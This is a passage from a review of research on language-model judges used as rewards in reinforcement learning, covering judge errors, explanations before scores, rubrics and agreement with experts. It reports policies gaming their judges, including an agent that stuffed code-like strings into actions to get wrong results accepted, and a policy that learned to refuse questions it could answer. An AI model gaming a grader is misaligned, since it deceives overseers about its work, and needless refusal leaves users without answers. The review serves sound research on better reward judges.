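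Policies do find such flaws without seeding, as seven-billion-parameter policies did in the runs that Zhao and colleagues and Huang and colleagues describe. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that use tools such as email and calendars, reports a case outside mathematics. During reinforcement learning, an agent began to put strings resembling increasingly complex code into its actions, which overwhelmed the judge and led it to accept wrong results. The developers added a general check on style, and the problem stopped.

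### Which errors a policy inherits

Judges also reject good answers, and a policy can learn from those errors too. Yue and Vance found with their artificial graders that a policy carries a grader's preference for a form of answer over to new questions. In their experiments with real judges, errors about a kind of question carried over as well.

Yue and Vance trained Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned a reward of 1, a rejected answer 0 and "I don't know" 0.5. The judges, which saw no reference answers, accepted many wrong answers at their default settings, so the policies never learned to abstain. The researchers therefore raised the threshold for acceptance. At the strictest setting, a judge accepted 35% of the untrained policy's answers.

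Policies learned to give wrong answers that their judge accepted, but mostly only on the questions they were trained on. On those questions, a judge accepted the wrong answers of the policy it had trained 34 percentage points more often than other judges did, compared with 3 points more often on new questions.

Rejecting correct answers did more damage. The training set included 12 questions about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama answered correctly. One strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. Llama was then tested on other former-state capitals, which it had also answered correctly before training. It refused 98% of these questions but still named the capitals of present-day countries. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know", Llama still gave the right capital for 94% of the questions it had refused.

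To confirm the cause, they copied the set of verdicts and corrected by hand only those on the 12 answers.

| Correct answers rejected, out of 12 | Unseen former-state capitals Llama refused |
|---|---|
| 0 | 31% |
| 4 | 85% |
| 8 | 91% |
| 12 | 97% |

The 31% in the first row comes from the grader's general strictness, since it still rejected many other correct answers. With a more lenient grader, which accepted about as many answers as an answer key would, changing the same 12 verdicts raised refusals from 5% to 90%. In the strictest setting, the Llama policy also refused to give most of the former-state capitals that its own judge would have accepted.

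This qualifies the finding by Egashira and colleagues that rejecting correct answers does comparatively little harm. In their arithmetic task, the policy could earn the reward by writing a correct answer differently. Here, the easiest way to avoid a rejection was to stop answering that kind of question. Overall accuracy and the overall refusal rate would not reveal the loss, because a policy trained with the same number of random rejections refuses about as often, but on other questions.

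If this also happens in medical training, a judge that wrongly rejects good advice about newborns could teach a policy to refer every parent elsewhere. Yue and Vance have not shown that it does happen there. In their one attempt on a different task, deciding when to refuse requests, the judges' rejections did not cluster by category.

### Why a panel keeps shared errors

Using several judges removes errors that only one of them makes, but judges from different developers often make the same errors. On the dataset with the capitals, when one of Yue and Vance's judges rejected a correct answer, at least two of three others also rejected it in 76% to 88% of cases. A majority vote of five judges separated right from wrong answers better than any single member. But when the vote was as strict as the single judges, it rejected 10 or 11 of the 12 former-state capitals, and the policies trained with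 it refused 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the unseen ones.

A more lenient panel might do better. By Yue and Vance's count, a panel that rewarded as many wrong answers as moderately strict single judges did would have rejected only two to four of the 12. However, Yue and Vance did not train a policy with such a panel.

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found the same weakness with the opposite kind of error. A four-billion-parameter Qwen model answered school maths problems in a format that suppressed its reasoning, judged its own answers without reference answers, and trained on those judgments. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Llama and Gemma judges also accepted more of its wrong answers after training.

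A panel that required all three judges to agree accepted 44% of the wrong answers before training and 55% after it. If the judges had erred independently, the panel would have accepted 24% and 47%, the products of their individual rates. Shared errors therefore weakened the panel both before and after training, but after training each judge accepted so many wrong answers that even independent judges would have jointly accepted nearly half. Training directly against the unanimous panel did not help either.

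Zhou argues that no ordinary voting rule stops a policy from raising its reward by making its errors more convincing. Suppose every judge is more likely to accept a wrong answer the more plausible it looks. Then the panel is too, under any rule in which an extra "yes" never turns acceptance into rejection. Requiring a unanimous vote lowers the acceptance rate at a given level of plausibility, but the rate still rises as answers become more plausible. An effective panel needs at least one judge that rejects the plausible wrong answers that the others accept.

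In Zhou's experiments, making the judge commit to its own solution before using the policy's answer cut the false-positive rate from 71.9% to 1.2%. Instead of using a judge, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the untrained policy. They rewarded the most common answer if at least 20 samples agreed on it, and "I don't know" otherwise. On average, the resulting policies scored within 0.2 points out of 100 of those trained with an answer key, and they refused only about a tenth of the questions about former-state capitals whose answers they knew. One of the six combinations of policy and dataset needed a stricter cut-off, and finding it requires some labelled answers. Both remedies depend on comparing short final answers, so neither works for tasks that don't have one, such as advising a worried parent.

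## Reasoning before the score on fixed test sets

Zhou's judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it first had to commit to its own solution. Medical advice and stories have no final answer to commit to, so developers often ask the judge to give its reasons before the score. Experiments on fixed sets of answers, where no policy is training against the judge, have had conflicting results on whether giving reasons first makes the scores more accurate.

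A judge that writes its reasons before the score can work in steps. It can count words, redo a sum or note an omission, then compute the score from text that includes what it wrote. If it must reply with a number at once, it has to find and weigh the faults in the computation that produces a single token.

This shows only that the score can depend on the reasons. If the judge is already more likely to choose one answer when it starts to write, the reasons may just justify that choice.

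### Thinking traces on RewardBench

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters with their thinking traces switched on and off. The judges picked the better of two answers from RewardBench and saw every pair in both orders. These are the accuracies of the largest model:

| Category | Without a trace | With a trace |
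|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 96.1% |
| Chat Hard | 60.1% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| Reasoning | 77.1% | 96.1% |
| Average | 79.1% | 89.7% |

Writing a reasoning trace before the score added 10.5 points and took 1.82 times as much computation. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt instead added 4.5 points and took about eight times as much. The smaller models also gained about 10 points on average with a trace, but the smallest stayed near chance on Chat Hard and Safety.

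About nine-tenths of the largest model's gain came from two categories, Reasoning and Chat Hard. Reasoning consists of maths and code, where a judge can check the steps. Chat Hard includes pairs from LLMBar, in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. On ordinary chat the trace added one point, although the judge could have gained at most five. The results are therefore good evidence that a trace helps a judge find a definite error or avoid being misled by superficial appeal. They are weaker evidence that it helps a judge choose between two decent replies to a worried parent, where neither contains a mistake the judge could check.

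On safety questions, a judge with a written rubric but no reasoning trace scored 95.3%, while a judge with a trace but no rubric scored 87.7%. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, which depends on specific rules about what to refuse, and a judge can't work out a developer's rules by reasoning more.

A further test measured how often judges kept their verdicts after irrelevant changes. To test for length bias, a separate model made the worse answer in each pair longer. The 4-billion-parameter judge kept its verdict 73.9% of the time without a reasoning trace and 83.5% with one, so reasoning removed roughly a third of the reversals. Across six kinds of bias, reasoning raised the average from about 85% to 91%. The judges sampled their replies with some randomness, so a few verdicts would probably have changed on a second run anyway.

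Soumik found the opposite with GPT-4o, whose preference for longer answers grew when the prompt required a step-by-step analysis. GPT-4o has no trained thinking mode, and writing an analysis on request may lead a judge to praise detail more without making it better at checking answers.

### Consistency with the explanation removed

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges without human labels. Its test suite, SAGE, has 650 questions with six answers each. A judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, and the main measure is the share of pairs on which its two verdicts conflict. In the easy set, the six answers come from models of very different ability. In the hard set, they all come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which makes them similar to a group of answers in GRPO.

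With the main prompt, the judges had to give an explanation and then a verdict. In a follow-up, they had to give only the verdict. The table shows the share of conflicting pairs for six of the 13 judges.

| Judge | Easy, with explanation | Easy, without | Hard, with explanation | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5-Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
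| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

Without the explanation, 10 of the 13 judges became less consistent on easy pairs. On hard pairs, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. Feng and colleagues conclude that weaker judges need the explanation and that some of the strongest do not. The results fit this only loosely, however. GPT-4o-mini was the second least consistent judge on hard pairs, yet it improved without an explanation. Qwen3-30B got much worse, while the smaller Qwen3-4B hardly changed.

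The follow-up probably didn't remove the reasoning for some judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 generate reasoning before they reply, and may still do so when told to leave the explanation out of the reply. To vary the reasoning directly, the team ran gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, at three levels of reasoning effort. The model became somewhat more consistent as the effort increased.

A judge can also be consistent without being accurate. One that always chose the longer answer, or called every pair a tie, would never contradict itself. Across the 13 judges, the share of conflicting pairs had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on questions with known winners. This share is therefore useful for comparing judges, but it is weaker evidence that a change of prompt has made a given judge more or less accurate.

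Part of the problem may be that a judge uses different criteria each time it writes an explanation. When Feng and colleagues had the judge write its criteria once per question and reuse them for every pair, conflicts fell by 16.1%. Producing more text did not reliably reduce them. Having several copies of Qwen3-4B debate before deciding raised conflicts on easy pairs from 12.9% to 33.4%.

### How one explanation narrows the score

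The strongest results against explanations come from a closer look at the score itself. Before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to each possible one. The program usually takes the most likely score and discards the rest. It could instead take the mean, with each score weighted by its probability:

mean score = sum of (score × probability of that score)

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested both methods on four judges, with and without a short explanation before the score. The judges scored answers from 1 to 9. A judge was counted as right if it gave the higher score to the answer people preferred, and half right if it scored the two answers equally. With the mean, the judges did better without an explanation in 30 of 40 comparisons. The table gives the accuracy on RewardBench when judges scored each answer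 separately.

| Judge | Most likely score, with explanation | Most likely score, without | Mean, with explanation | Mean, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 64.3% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 75.2% |

Dropping the explanation added 6.5 points on average when the mean of the judge's probability distribution over scores was used, but only 1.4 when the most likely score was used. The explanation therefore did little harm to the most likely score, and most of the loss came from making the probabilities of the other scores less informative.

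Suppose a judge considers two replies to the parent of the feverish baby. For answer A, it gives a 7 a probability of 0.6 and an 8 a probability of 0.4. Answer B leaves out the urgent visit to the doctor, and the judge gives it a 7 with probability 0.6 and a 5 with probability 0.4. The most likely score is 7 for both. The means differ:

- Answer A: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4
- Answer B: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 5 = 6.2

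Now the judge writes one line before it scores B. If the line praises the clear advice on fluids, nearly all the probability moves to 7, because the 40% chance of a 5 came from the possibility that the judge would focus on the omission instead. If the judge also gives A a 7, the scores are equal, both advantages in this group of two are zero, and training gets no signal. The mean scores from before the explanation would have given A an advantage of +1 and B −1.

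When the models wrote an explanation before the score, the average standard deviation of GPT-4o's score for a single answer fell from about 0.82 to 0.31 points on the nine-point scale. Llama's fell from about 0.81 to 0.48.

The uncertainty remains, because a different explanation might have led to a different score. If the judge samples its explanations at random and 40% of them mention the omission, B's average score over many samples returns to 6.2. With only one sampled score per answer, A would score higher 64% of the time and tie with B the other 36%, so training would still move towards A, but with more noise. Wang, Zhang and Choi had the judge choose the most likely token at each step, which in principle yields the same explanation every time. They did not test averaging over several explanations, which would take several times as much computation.

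An explanation also doesn't make ties more common. Llama's most likely scores tied on 35% of RewardBench pairs without an explanation and 27% with one, and GPT-4o's tied on 17% and 13%. A and B already had the same most likely score before the judge wrote anything. The explanation removes information that could break the tie. On Llama's tied pairs, the mean picked the right answer 69% of the time without an explanation and 60% with one. Since a tie counts as half right, breaking ties on 35% of pairs with 69% accuracy adds about 0.35 × (69 − 50) = 6.7 points. That is nearly all of the 7.1 points Llama gained from using the mean instead of the most likely score.

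Removing the explanation would therefore give a trainer more ties, and so less signal, if they use only the written score, but a more accurate ranking if they use the mean.

Breaking ties has a drawback in GRPO, though, because the mean reflects slight preferences for length as well as for quality. In the earlier four-answer example, whole-number scores could remove the smaller length bias, but the means could preserve it, and dividing by the standard deviation would then restore it to full strength. Wang, Zhang and Choi trained no policies, so their results don't show which effect is larger.

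### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement disappears when the experiments use the same format. Jayarao and colleagues asked judges to name the better of two answers and took each choice from the judge's written output. Wang, Zhang and Choi also ran that test, and Llama 3.1 8B was right 58.9% of the time without an explanation and 68.9% with one. That 10-point gain is almost as large as the 10.5 points Qwen3-4B gained from a thinking trace. The two other small judges also improved, but GPT-4o did 1.3 points worse with an explanation.

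The contrast between formats is largest in maths and code, again for Llama and with the mean. Dropping the explanation raised Llama's accuracy from 70.2% to 81.9% when it scored answers separately, but lowered it from 78.3% to 64.6% when it had to name a winner. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two answers at once is too much for a small judge without an intermediate step. Scoring each answer can serve as that step, since Llama did better without an explanation when it saw both answers but gave each a score (76.8% against 72.1% across RewardBench).

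An explanation also matters more to a judge that struggles with the task. With GPT-4o as the judge, explanations changed the RewardBench average by less than two points in every format, whichever way the program read the score. The scale also has an effect. When GPT-4o scored answers from 1 to 99 and the program took the most likely score, GPT-4o did better with an explanation (86.1%) than without one (81.7%).

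*On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off in LLM Conditioning* reports a smaller result that fits the pattern for separate scores. It used OLMo 2, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to score passages from 0 to 2.

The 2026 paper reports that the judge agreed more closely with human annotators when it gave the score before the explanation. Because only the score was needed, giving it first also cut the output from about 150 tokens per judgement to 10.

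Two experiments on position bias measured different things, and their results seem to disagree. Jayarao and colleagues found that thinking made verdicts more stable when the answers swapped places, while Wang, Zhang and Choi found that explanations made severe position bias more common. Without an explanation, a judge might give answer A a 60% chance of being better in one order and 40% in the other. With an explanation, it might give 99% and 1%. Each case counts as one reversed verdict, but the gap between the probabilities is 0.2 in the first and 0.98 in the second. For GPT-4o, the average gap was about 0.09 with or without an explanation, but the average squared gap rose from 0.037 to 0.083 with one, because large gaps became more common and small ones presumably became rarer.

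Most GRPO set-ups score each answer separately, so the pairwise results may not apply to them. On SAGE's hard pairs, each judge's separate scores agreed with its own pairwise choices at most 42% of the time, with or without an explanation. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested separate scores, but with short explanations from models without a trained thinking mode. A judge with such a mode might lose less information, or it might put even more probability on a single score.

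### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

A judge's accuracy doesn't show whether its written reasons produced its verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* tested this by changing the metadata labels that judges saw alongside summaries. The judges often adapted their explanations to the labels, which suggests they were justifying a verdict after the fact. A more structured reasoning prompt reduced the problem. The experiment covered only summarisation, and the paper reported no confidence intervals.

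Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, compared judges' reasons with those of human experts. The researchers, many of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, started from a dataset in which experts had explained why they preferred one answer to another. Their measure, rationale consistency, works in three steps:

1. GPT-5 splits each expert's explanation into separate points and drops vague or repeated ones. The team kept examples with three to seven points.
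2. The judge lists a fixed number of reasons, such as five, in order of importance and then picks an answer.
3. Another language model matches the judge's reasons to the expert's points and scores each match from 0 to 1. Each reason can match only one point, so a single broad remark can't earn credit several times.

The judge's result on an example is the total match score divided by the number of expert points, and rationale consistency is the average of these results over all examples.

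In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The expert preferred answer B and made four points, including that answer A never named the product and exceeded the limit. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose B, but o3's reasoning included three of the expert's four points and o3-mini's included none. O3-mini's reasoning cited B's emoji as a strength and repeated B's claim that its advertisements were under 100 characters without checking it.

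The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4. On the full test, o3-mini picked the preferred answer about as often as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The measure seems fairly robust, since replacing the model that did the matching barely changed the scores. The judges also ranked similarly on a separate set of 207 creative-writing examples with different annotators.

A judge can score 0.4 without 60% of its reasons being wrong. If it is limited to five reasons and the expert made seven points, it can score at most 5/7, or 0.71. It also gets no credit for a valid reason that the expert left out. Two experts might share only some of their reasons, so a second expert's score would be a fairer ceiling than 1. The Qwen team calls right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to a model hiding its aims, but the measure shows only that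 the reasons differ from an expert's. A high score doesn't prove that the reasons caused the verdict either, because a judge could list the expert's points and decide on other grounds.

### Rewarding the reasons as well

The team then used GRPO to train judges in two ways. One reward was 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. The other multiplied that number by a score for the reasons:

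reward = verdict (1 or 0) × (sum of the precision at each matched reason) / (number of expert points)

Precision at a place in the list is the share of reasons up to that place that match an expert's point. Suppose the expert made four points and the judge's first and third reasons match. The reward for a correct verdict is then (1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42. If the second and third reasons match instead, it is (1/2 + 2/3)/4 = 0.29. A judge therefore gets a higher reward for putting the important reasons first, and no reward if its verdict is wrong.

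| Measure | Before training | Verdict only | Verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, same kind of data | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.372 |
| Rationale consistency, creative writing | 0.239 | 0.168 | 0.253 |
| Reasons that praise one answer without comparing | 17.8% | 62.0% | 0.05% |

Both methods taught the judge to pick the right answer about equally well during training, but its reasons got worse with the verdict-only reward. It checked less and fell back on remarks such as one answer being more detailed. Such reasons would favour longer answers, although the team did not test the judges for length bias directly.

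Rewarding the judge's reasons reversed the decline. The rise from 0.251 to 0.372 is partly to be expected, because the reward measured nearly the same thing as the test. On creative writing, the judge ended only slightly above its starting level, so most of the benefit there came from avoiding the damage caused by verdict-only training.

Verdicts on new tests improved along with the reasons. For the larger of two judges, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench, which tests for subtle errors and style bias. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult knowledge and reasoning questions, it rose from 75.7% to 82.0%. The team attributes the gain to sounder judgement, but some of it may come from the extra information in the combined reward. When every sampled judgement in a group picks the right answer, only the combined reward still distinguishes them, by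 the quality of their reasons.

The team also trained a policy with each judge. On Arena Hard v2, the policy trained with the judge rewarded for its reasons scored 69.1% on creative writing, and the policy trained with the other judge scored 62.0%. On hard prompts, they scored 21.2% and 19.1% respectively, with overlapping confidence intervals. The benchmark's own judge may share some of the trained judges' preferences.

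In another run, the team rewarded the judge only for its reasons, and it then gave verdicts that contradicted them. Training that improves a judge's reasons therefore doesn't ensure that its verdicts follow from them.

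## An itemised list of criteria instead of one overall score

A judge can write its reasons and then give an overall score that contradicts them. If the judge instead gives a verdict on each criterion in a rubric and a program adds up the verdicts, the total is always consistent with them.

Itemising should also make the judge check for omissions. A warm, well-organised reply about the feverish baby may contain no errors but omit the need for urgent care, and a judge asked for an overall score may still give it an 8. A judge with a criterion for urgent care has to mark it as unmet. Each verdict is also recorded, so a doctor can check that one without regrading the whole reply. *Prosa* (2026), a benchmark of Brazilian Portuguese chats, adds that an overall score needs a strong judge because it requires combining many considerations, while each separate verdict is a simpler decision.

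Itemised grading predates its use in training. In *SKILL-MIX*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 and Llama 2 grade short texts and found that both models were unreliable at adding up points, so the researchers asked for a separate grade on each component and added the grades with a short script. They also found it easier to spot-check grades when the grader had a rubric and gave its reasons.

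In *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often judges overlook omissions. They built 12 artificial cloud systems with known security problems and had three Claude models judge reports on the systems. When the judges had no criteria, Sonnet 5.5 passed every report that missed a planted problem, Haiku 5.5 passed 83% and Opus 5.5 passed 75%. With six hand-written yes-or-no checks for each system, Sonnet rejected every flawed report and still passed 96% of the correct ones.

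The criteria seem to have mattered more than the list format. Asgari and colleagues also gave Sonnet the same six checks as a single paragraph, and as items to score from 1 to 5. With both versions, Sonnet caught every flaw and passed 96% to 98% of the correct reports. Most of the evidence for itemising comes from experiments that compare a rubric with a plain rating, and these change the information the judge is given as well as how it scores.

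### RAND's comparison of five methods

Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, compared five ways of prompting a judge for RAND, an American research institute:

- **Single rubric:** the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one score in one call.
- **List of items:** the judge gives each item 0 or 1 in a separate call, and a program adds them up.
- **Criteria decomposition:** another model splits a descriptive rubric into criteria and subcriteria, and a program tunes their weights on synthetic answers.
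- **Metaprompting:** a model rewrites the rubric, adding a persona for the judge, decision steps and required justifications.
- **DSPy:** a software tool revises the prompt automatically to reduce errors on synthetic answers.

The judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, the "mini" versions of both, and Claude 3.5 Haiku. All are old by now, and none is a reasoning model. They graded four kinds of text that experts had also scored: school essays (PERSUADE), responses to harmful requests (HarmBench), answers to specialised biology questions (BioTAQ) and transcripts of AI agents trying to order DNA (TwistDNA). The error is the average gap between the judge's score and the experts' score, as a fraction of the scale's range. On TwistDNA's scale of 0 to 6, an error of 0.04 is about a quarter of a point.

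Dev and colleagues tested each itemised method on only two of the benchmarks. The table gives averages over the five judges.

| Benchmark | Itemised method | Error, single rubric | Error, itemised | Judges that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioTAQ | List of items | 0.168 | 0.146 | 3 of 5 |
| TwistDNA | List of items | 0.058 | 0.092 | 0 of 5 |
| PERSUADE | Criteria decomposition | 0.129 | 0.156 | 0 of 5 |
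| HarmBench | Criteria decomposition | 0.119 | 0.257 | 0 of 5 |

The three judges that improved with the list on BioTAQ were the smaller ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria in one prompt. Almost all of the average gain comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose error fell from 0.263 to 0.155. The other four judges had an average error of about 0.144 with either method. On TwistDNA, the same three small judges did worse with the list, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

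The experts' own scoring procedure may explain more. BioTAQ's rubrics award one point per item, but on the other three benchmarks the experts judged each essay, response or transcript as a whole. Those are the three benchmarks where the single rubric won, and on them a judge that gives one overall score uses the same procedure as the experts. Its lower error there may therefore come as much from this match in procedure as from better judgement.

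Criteria decomposition was also at a disadvantage because a program had tuned the weights of its criteria on 85 synthetic essays. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the error was 0.090 on those essays and 0.142 on real ones. A list with weights chosen by an expert might do better.

Dev and colleagues' main finding was that the single rubric cut errors by 9 to 25 percentage points. This is little evidence about itemising, because the baselines, GPT-4.1 nano and Prometheus, used the single rubric too. They were weaker models, so the reduction shows that the newer or larger models graded better with the same method.

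### Agreement with people and agreement between judges

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, compare models' overall scores with people's overall scores and models' itemised scores with people's itemised scores, which avoids the mismatch in procedure. They measured agreement with Kendall's rank correlation. On one set of argumentative essays, GPT-4o reached 0.44 for the overall score and between 0.36 and 0.50 for five separate traits, such as organisation and word choice. Adding example essays and background raised agreement on the traits to between 0.47 and 0.55. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with people more on the overall score (0.58) than on any of the traits (0.49 to 0.56 without those additions). Across their experiments, more complex rubrics tended to lower agreement, as did cautious ways of combining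 the items, such as calling one essay better only if it was at least as good on every trait.

Itemising has a clearer effect on agreement between judges. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, replaced free scoring on a few broad dimensions with a fixed checklist for each question. The rank correlation between judges rose from 0.35 to 0.82, but the benchmark's developers had not yet compared the scores with those of human experts. That comparison matters because *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that splitting a rubric into small criteria and clarifying the disputed ones increased judges' agreement with each other but not with people. Judges that follow the same narrow wording will agree even if it leaves out what people value.

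The reliability of a total also depends on the items in it. *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) had language models fill in checklists on the quality of research reports. Totals based on items where models and people usually agreed ranked the studies much as people did, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.93. For items with low agreement, some correlations were near zero or negative. Adding criteria that the judge can't assess may therefore make the reward worse, even if each criterion is sensible.

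### Listing only the failures

*MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of military planning in which a model reads ten to twelve documents about an invented crisis and writes a brief. The judge, GPT-5.6 at high reasoning effort, checks the brief against 74 to 170 yes-or-no items written by experts. It returns only the items that the brief fails, each with a reason and either a short quotation or a note of what is missing. The program counts all other items as passed.

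One item required the brief to name the governments that had offered help. The brief mentioned only "willing regional partners", and the judge failed the item, citing this vague wording. A person can check such a verdict in seconds. But passed items leave no such record, and if the judge overlooks a requirement or its reply breaks off early, the brief scores too high. The scoring program therefore rejects malformed replies and queries the judge again.

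Four trained planners graded 190 of the same items. On 26 they split two against two. On the other 164, the judge agreed with the majority 78% of the time. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, which Cohen's kappa removes:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The majority marked 66% of the items as failed, and the judge marked 57%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would fail 0.66 × 0.57 = 38% of the items and both would pass 0.34 × 0.43 = 15%, so they would agree on about 52%. They actually agreed on 78%, so kappa is (0.78 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.54. The judge achieved a little over half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

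The planners' average kappa with one another was only 0.43, but this comparison makes the judge look better than it was. A majority is less erratic than one planner, and the judge's figure leaves out the 26 items that divided the planners. Against individual planners, the judge averaged 0.40. Against the majority of three planners, the judge averaged 0.46 and the planner left out averaged 0.52. The judge therefore agreed with the planners slightly less than a typical planner did.

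Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues used the same sample to choose between two versions of the prompt and to measure agreement, so their figures may be slightly optimistic. With the chosen prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached a kappa of 0.43 and Claude Opus 5 reached 0.34, so the format doesn't guarantee good agreement. They did not compare this format with one that asks for a verdict on every item.

### Rubrics as Rewards

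Gunjal and colleagues tested whether a rubric also makes a better training reward. They compared a weighted sum of verdicts on the rubric's criteria, an overall score from a judge that had read the same rubric, and an overall score given without a rubric. For both overall scores, they prompted the judge to give only a number, without reasons.

The best policies were trained with a language model that used an itemised rubric to give one overall score. On HealthBench, they scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than policies trained on the plain rating. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the gain was up to 7%. Policies trained on the sum of the verdicts for each criterion also beat the untrained policy, but did somewhat worse than those trained on the overall score with a rubric.

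The gain on GPQA-Diamond is smaller than the gain on HealthBench but more convincing, because GPQA-Diamond questions have known answers. HealthBench scores answers against rubrics, and GPT-4o-mini, which had supplied the training rewards, also judged these answers. The rubric format and the shared judge could both favour policies trained on rubrics.

A second experiment trained on HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others. It helps separate the effect of the rubric's content, because the judge gave a single overall score in every row.

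| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

A reference answer alone provided 7.8 of the 12 points that the best rubric gained. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from telling the judge what a good answer contains, and a rubric is one way to do that. In the main experiment, a fixed list of four general criteria, such as being correct and concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question, even though the judge gave a verdict on each of the four.

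Gunjal and colleagues conclude that rubrics help small judges most. On about 3,000 pairs of fixed answers, a rubric raised the accuracy of judges of every size, with the largest gains for the smallest. The training results are less regular:

| Judge used in training | Plain rating | Overall score with rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 22.0% | 26.7% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 24.9% | 25.0% |
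| Qwen, 32 billion | 25.4% | 26.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.3% | 27.9% |

The smallest judge gained 4.7 points, but the next smallest gained only 0.1, less than either of the stronger judges. So the training evidence that small judges benefit more comes from one model.

A later comparison with a larger policy, in *KMed-31B Technical Report*, favours the overall score for a different reason. Training on summed verdicts gave a higher raw score on HealthBench Professional than training on the overall score (68.3 to 64.1), but answers grew to about twice the length. After adjustment for length, training on the overall score gave the better result, 53.5 to 44.6.

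### Numbered reasons before a single score

A developer can have the judge write its own numbered list of reasons or faults before giving a single score, instead of supplying it with a rubric. A brief literature search in December 2026 found no experiment that compares this with an ordinary explanation, or with no explanation, while keeping everything else the same, though one may exist.

The closest studies to a direct test either change something else or lack a comparison. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* required a fixed number of ranked reasons before each verdict, but it compared ways of training the judge and had no version without the list. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends as good practice a prompt with four numbered criteria and a brief justification for each, followed by scores and a winner, rather than a prompt that asks only for A or B.

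Dev and colleagues' metaprompting also required justifications. On the school essays, its average error was 0.135, close to the single rubric's 0.129. On HarmBench it was 0.454, almost four times the single rubric's 0.119. Four of the five judges had errors of 0.436 or 0.437 there, although they differed widely in ability. This suggests that the rewritten rubric led them towards the same wrong scores, so the result is poor evidence against justifications.

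Asgari and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of the list format, because their list and paragraph contained the same checks. But their judge answered questions it was given, which is easier than finding faults itself. A direct test would have the same judge write either a paragraph or a numbered list of similar length before scoring answers, some with planted faults and some with none. It would compare the accuracy of the scores and count the faults the judge wrongly reports in the clean answers.

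### Whether a demand for faults produces invented ones

If a judge is told to list five faults in an answer that has only one, it must pad the list with trivial or false ones, which may then lower the score. Studies of fixed criteria provide only indirect evidence about this, because their judges don't have to find a set number of faults.

MA-Bench's judge had to report only failures, yet it was about as strict as the planners. On the 122 items that describe something a brief should contain, the majority of planners failed 73 and the judge failed 71. The published percentages imply that the judge failed about 10 of the 49 items that the majority had passed and passed about 12 of the 73 that the majority had failed, so its error rates in the two directions were similar. However, even the best model in the benchmark got only 62% of the items right, so the judge seldom had to look for faults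 in a nearly perfect brief.

The judge did worse on the 22 items about critical mistakes. The format was reversed for these items, so the judge had to list a mistake to show that the brief had avoided it. The planners found the mistake in 9% of cases and the judge in 45%. The judge's false reports of mistakes probably came from the reversed format, since it made them by leaving items off its list. Thirteen items about mistakes, critical or lesser, also had confusing wording that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues later corrected.

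In *Agent-ValueBench* (2026), three psychologists and a language model judge scored 1,080 rubric items from 0 to 2, and their scores matched on 91.8% of the items. When they differed, the judge had most often given full credit where the psychologists gave half.

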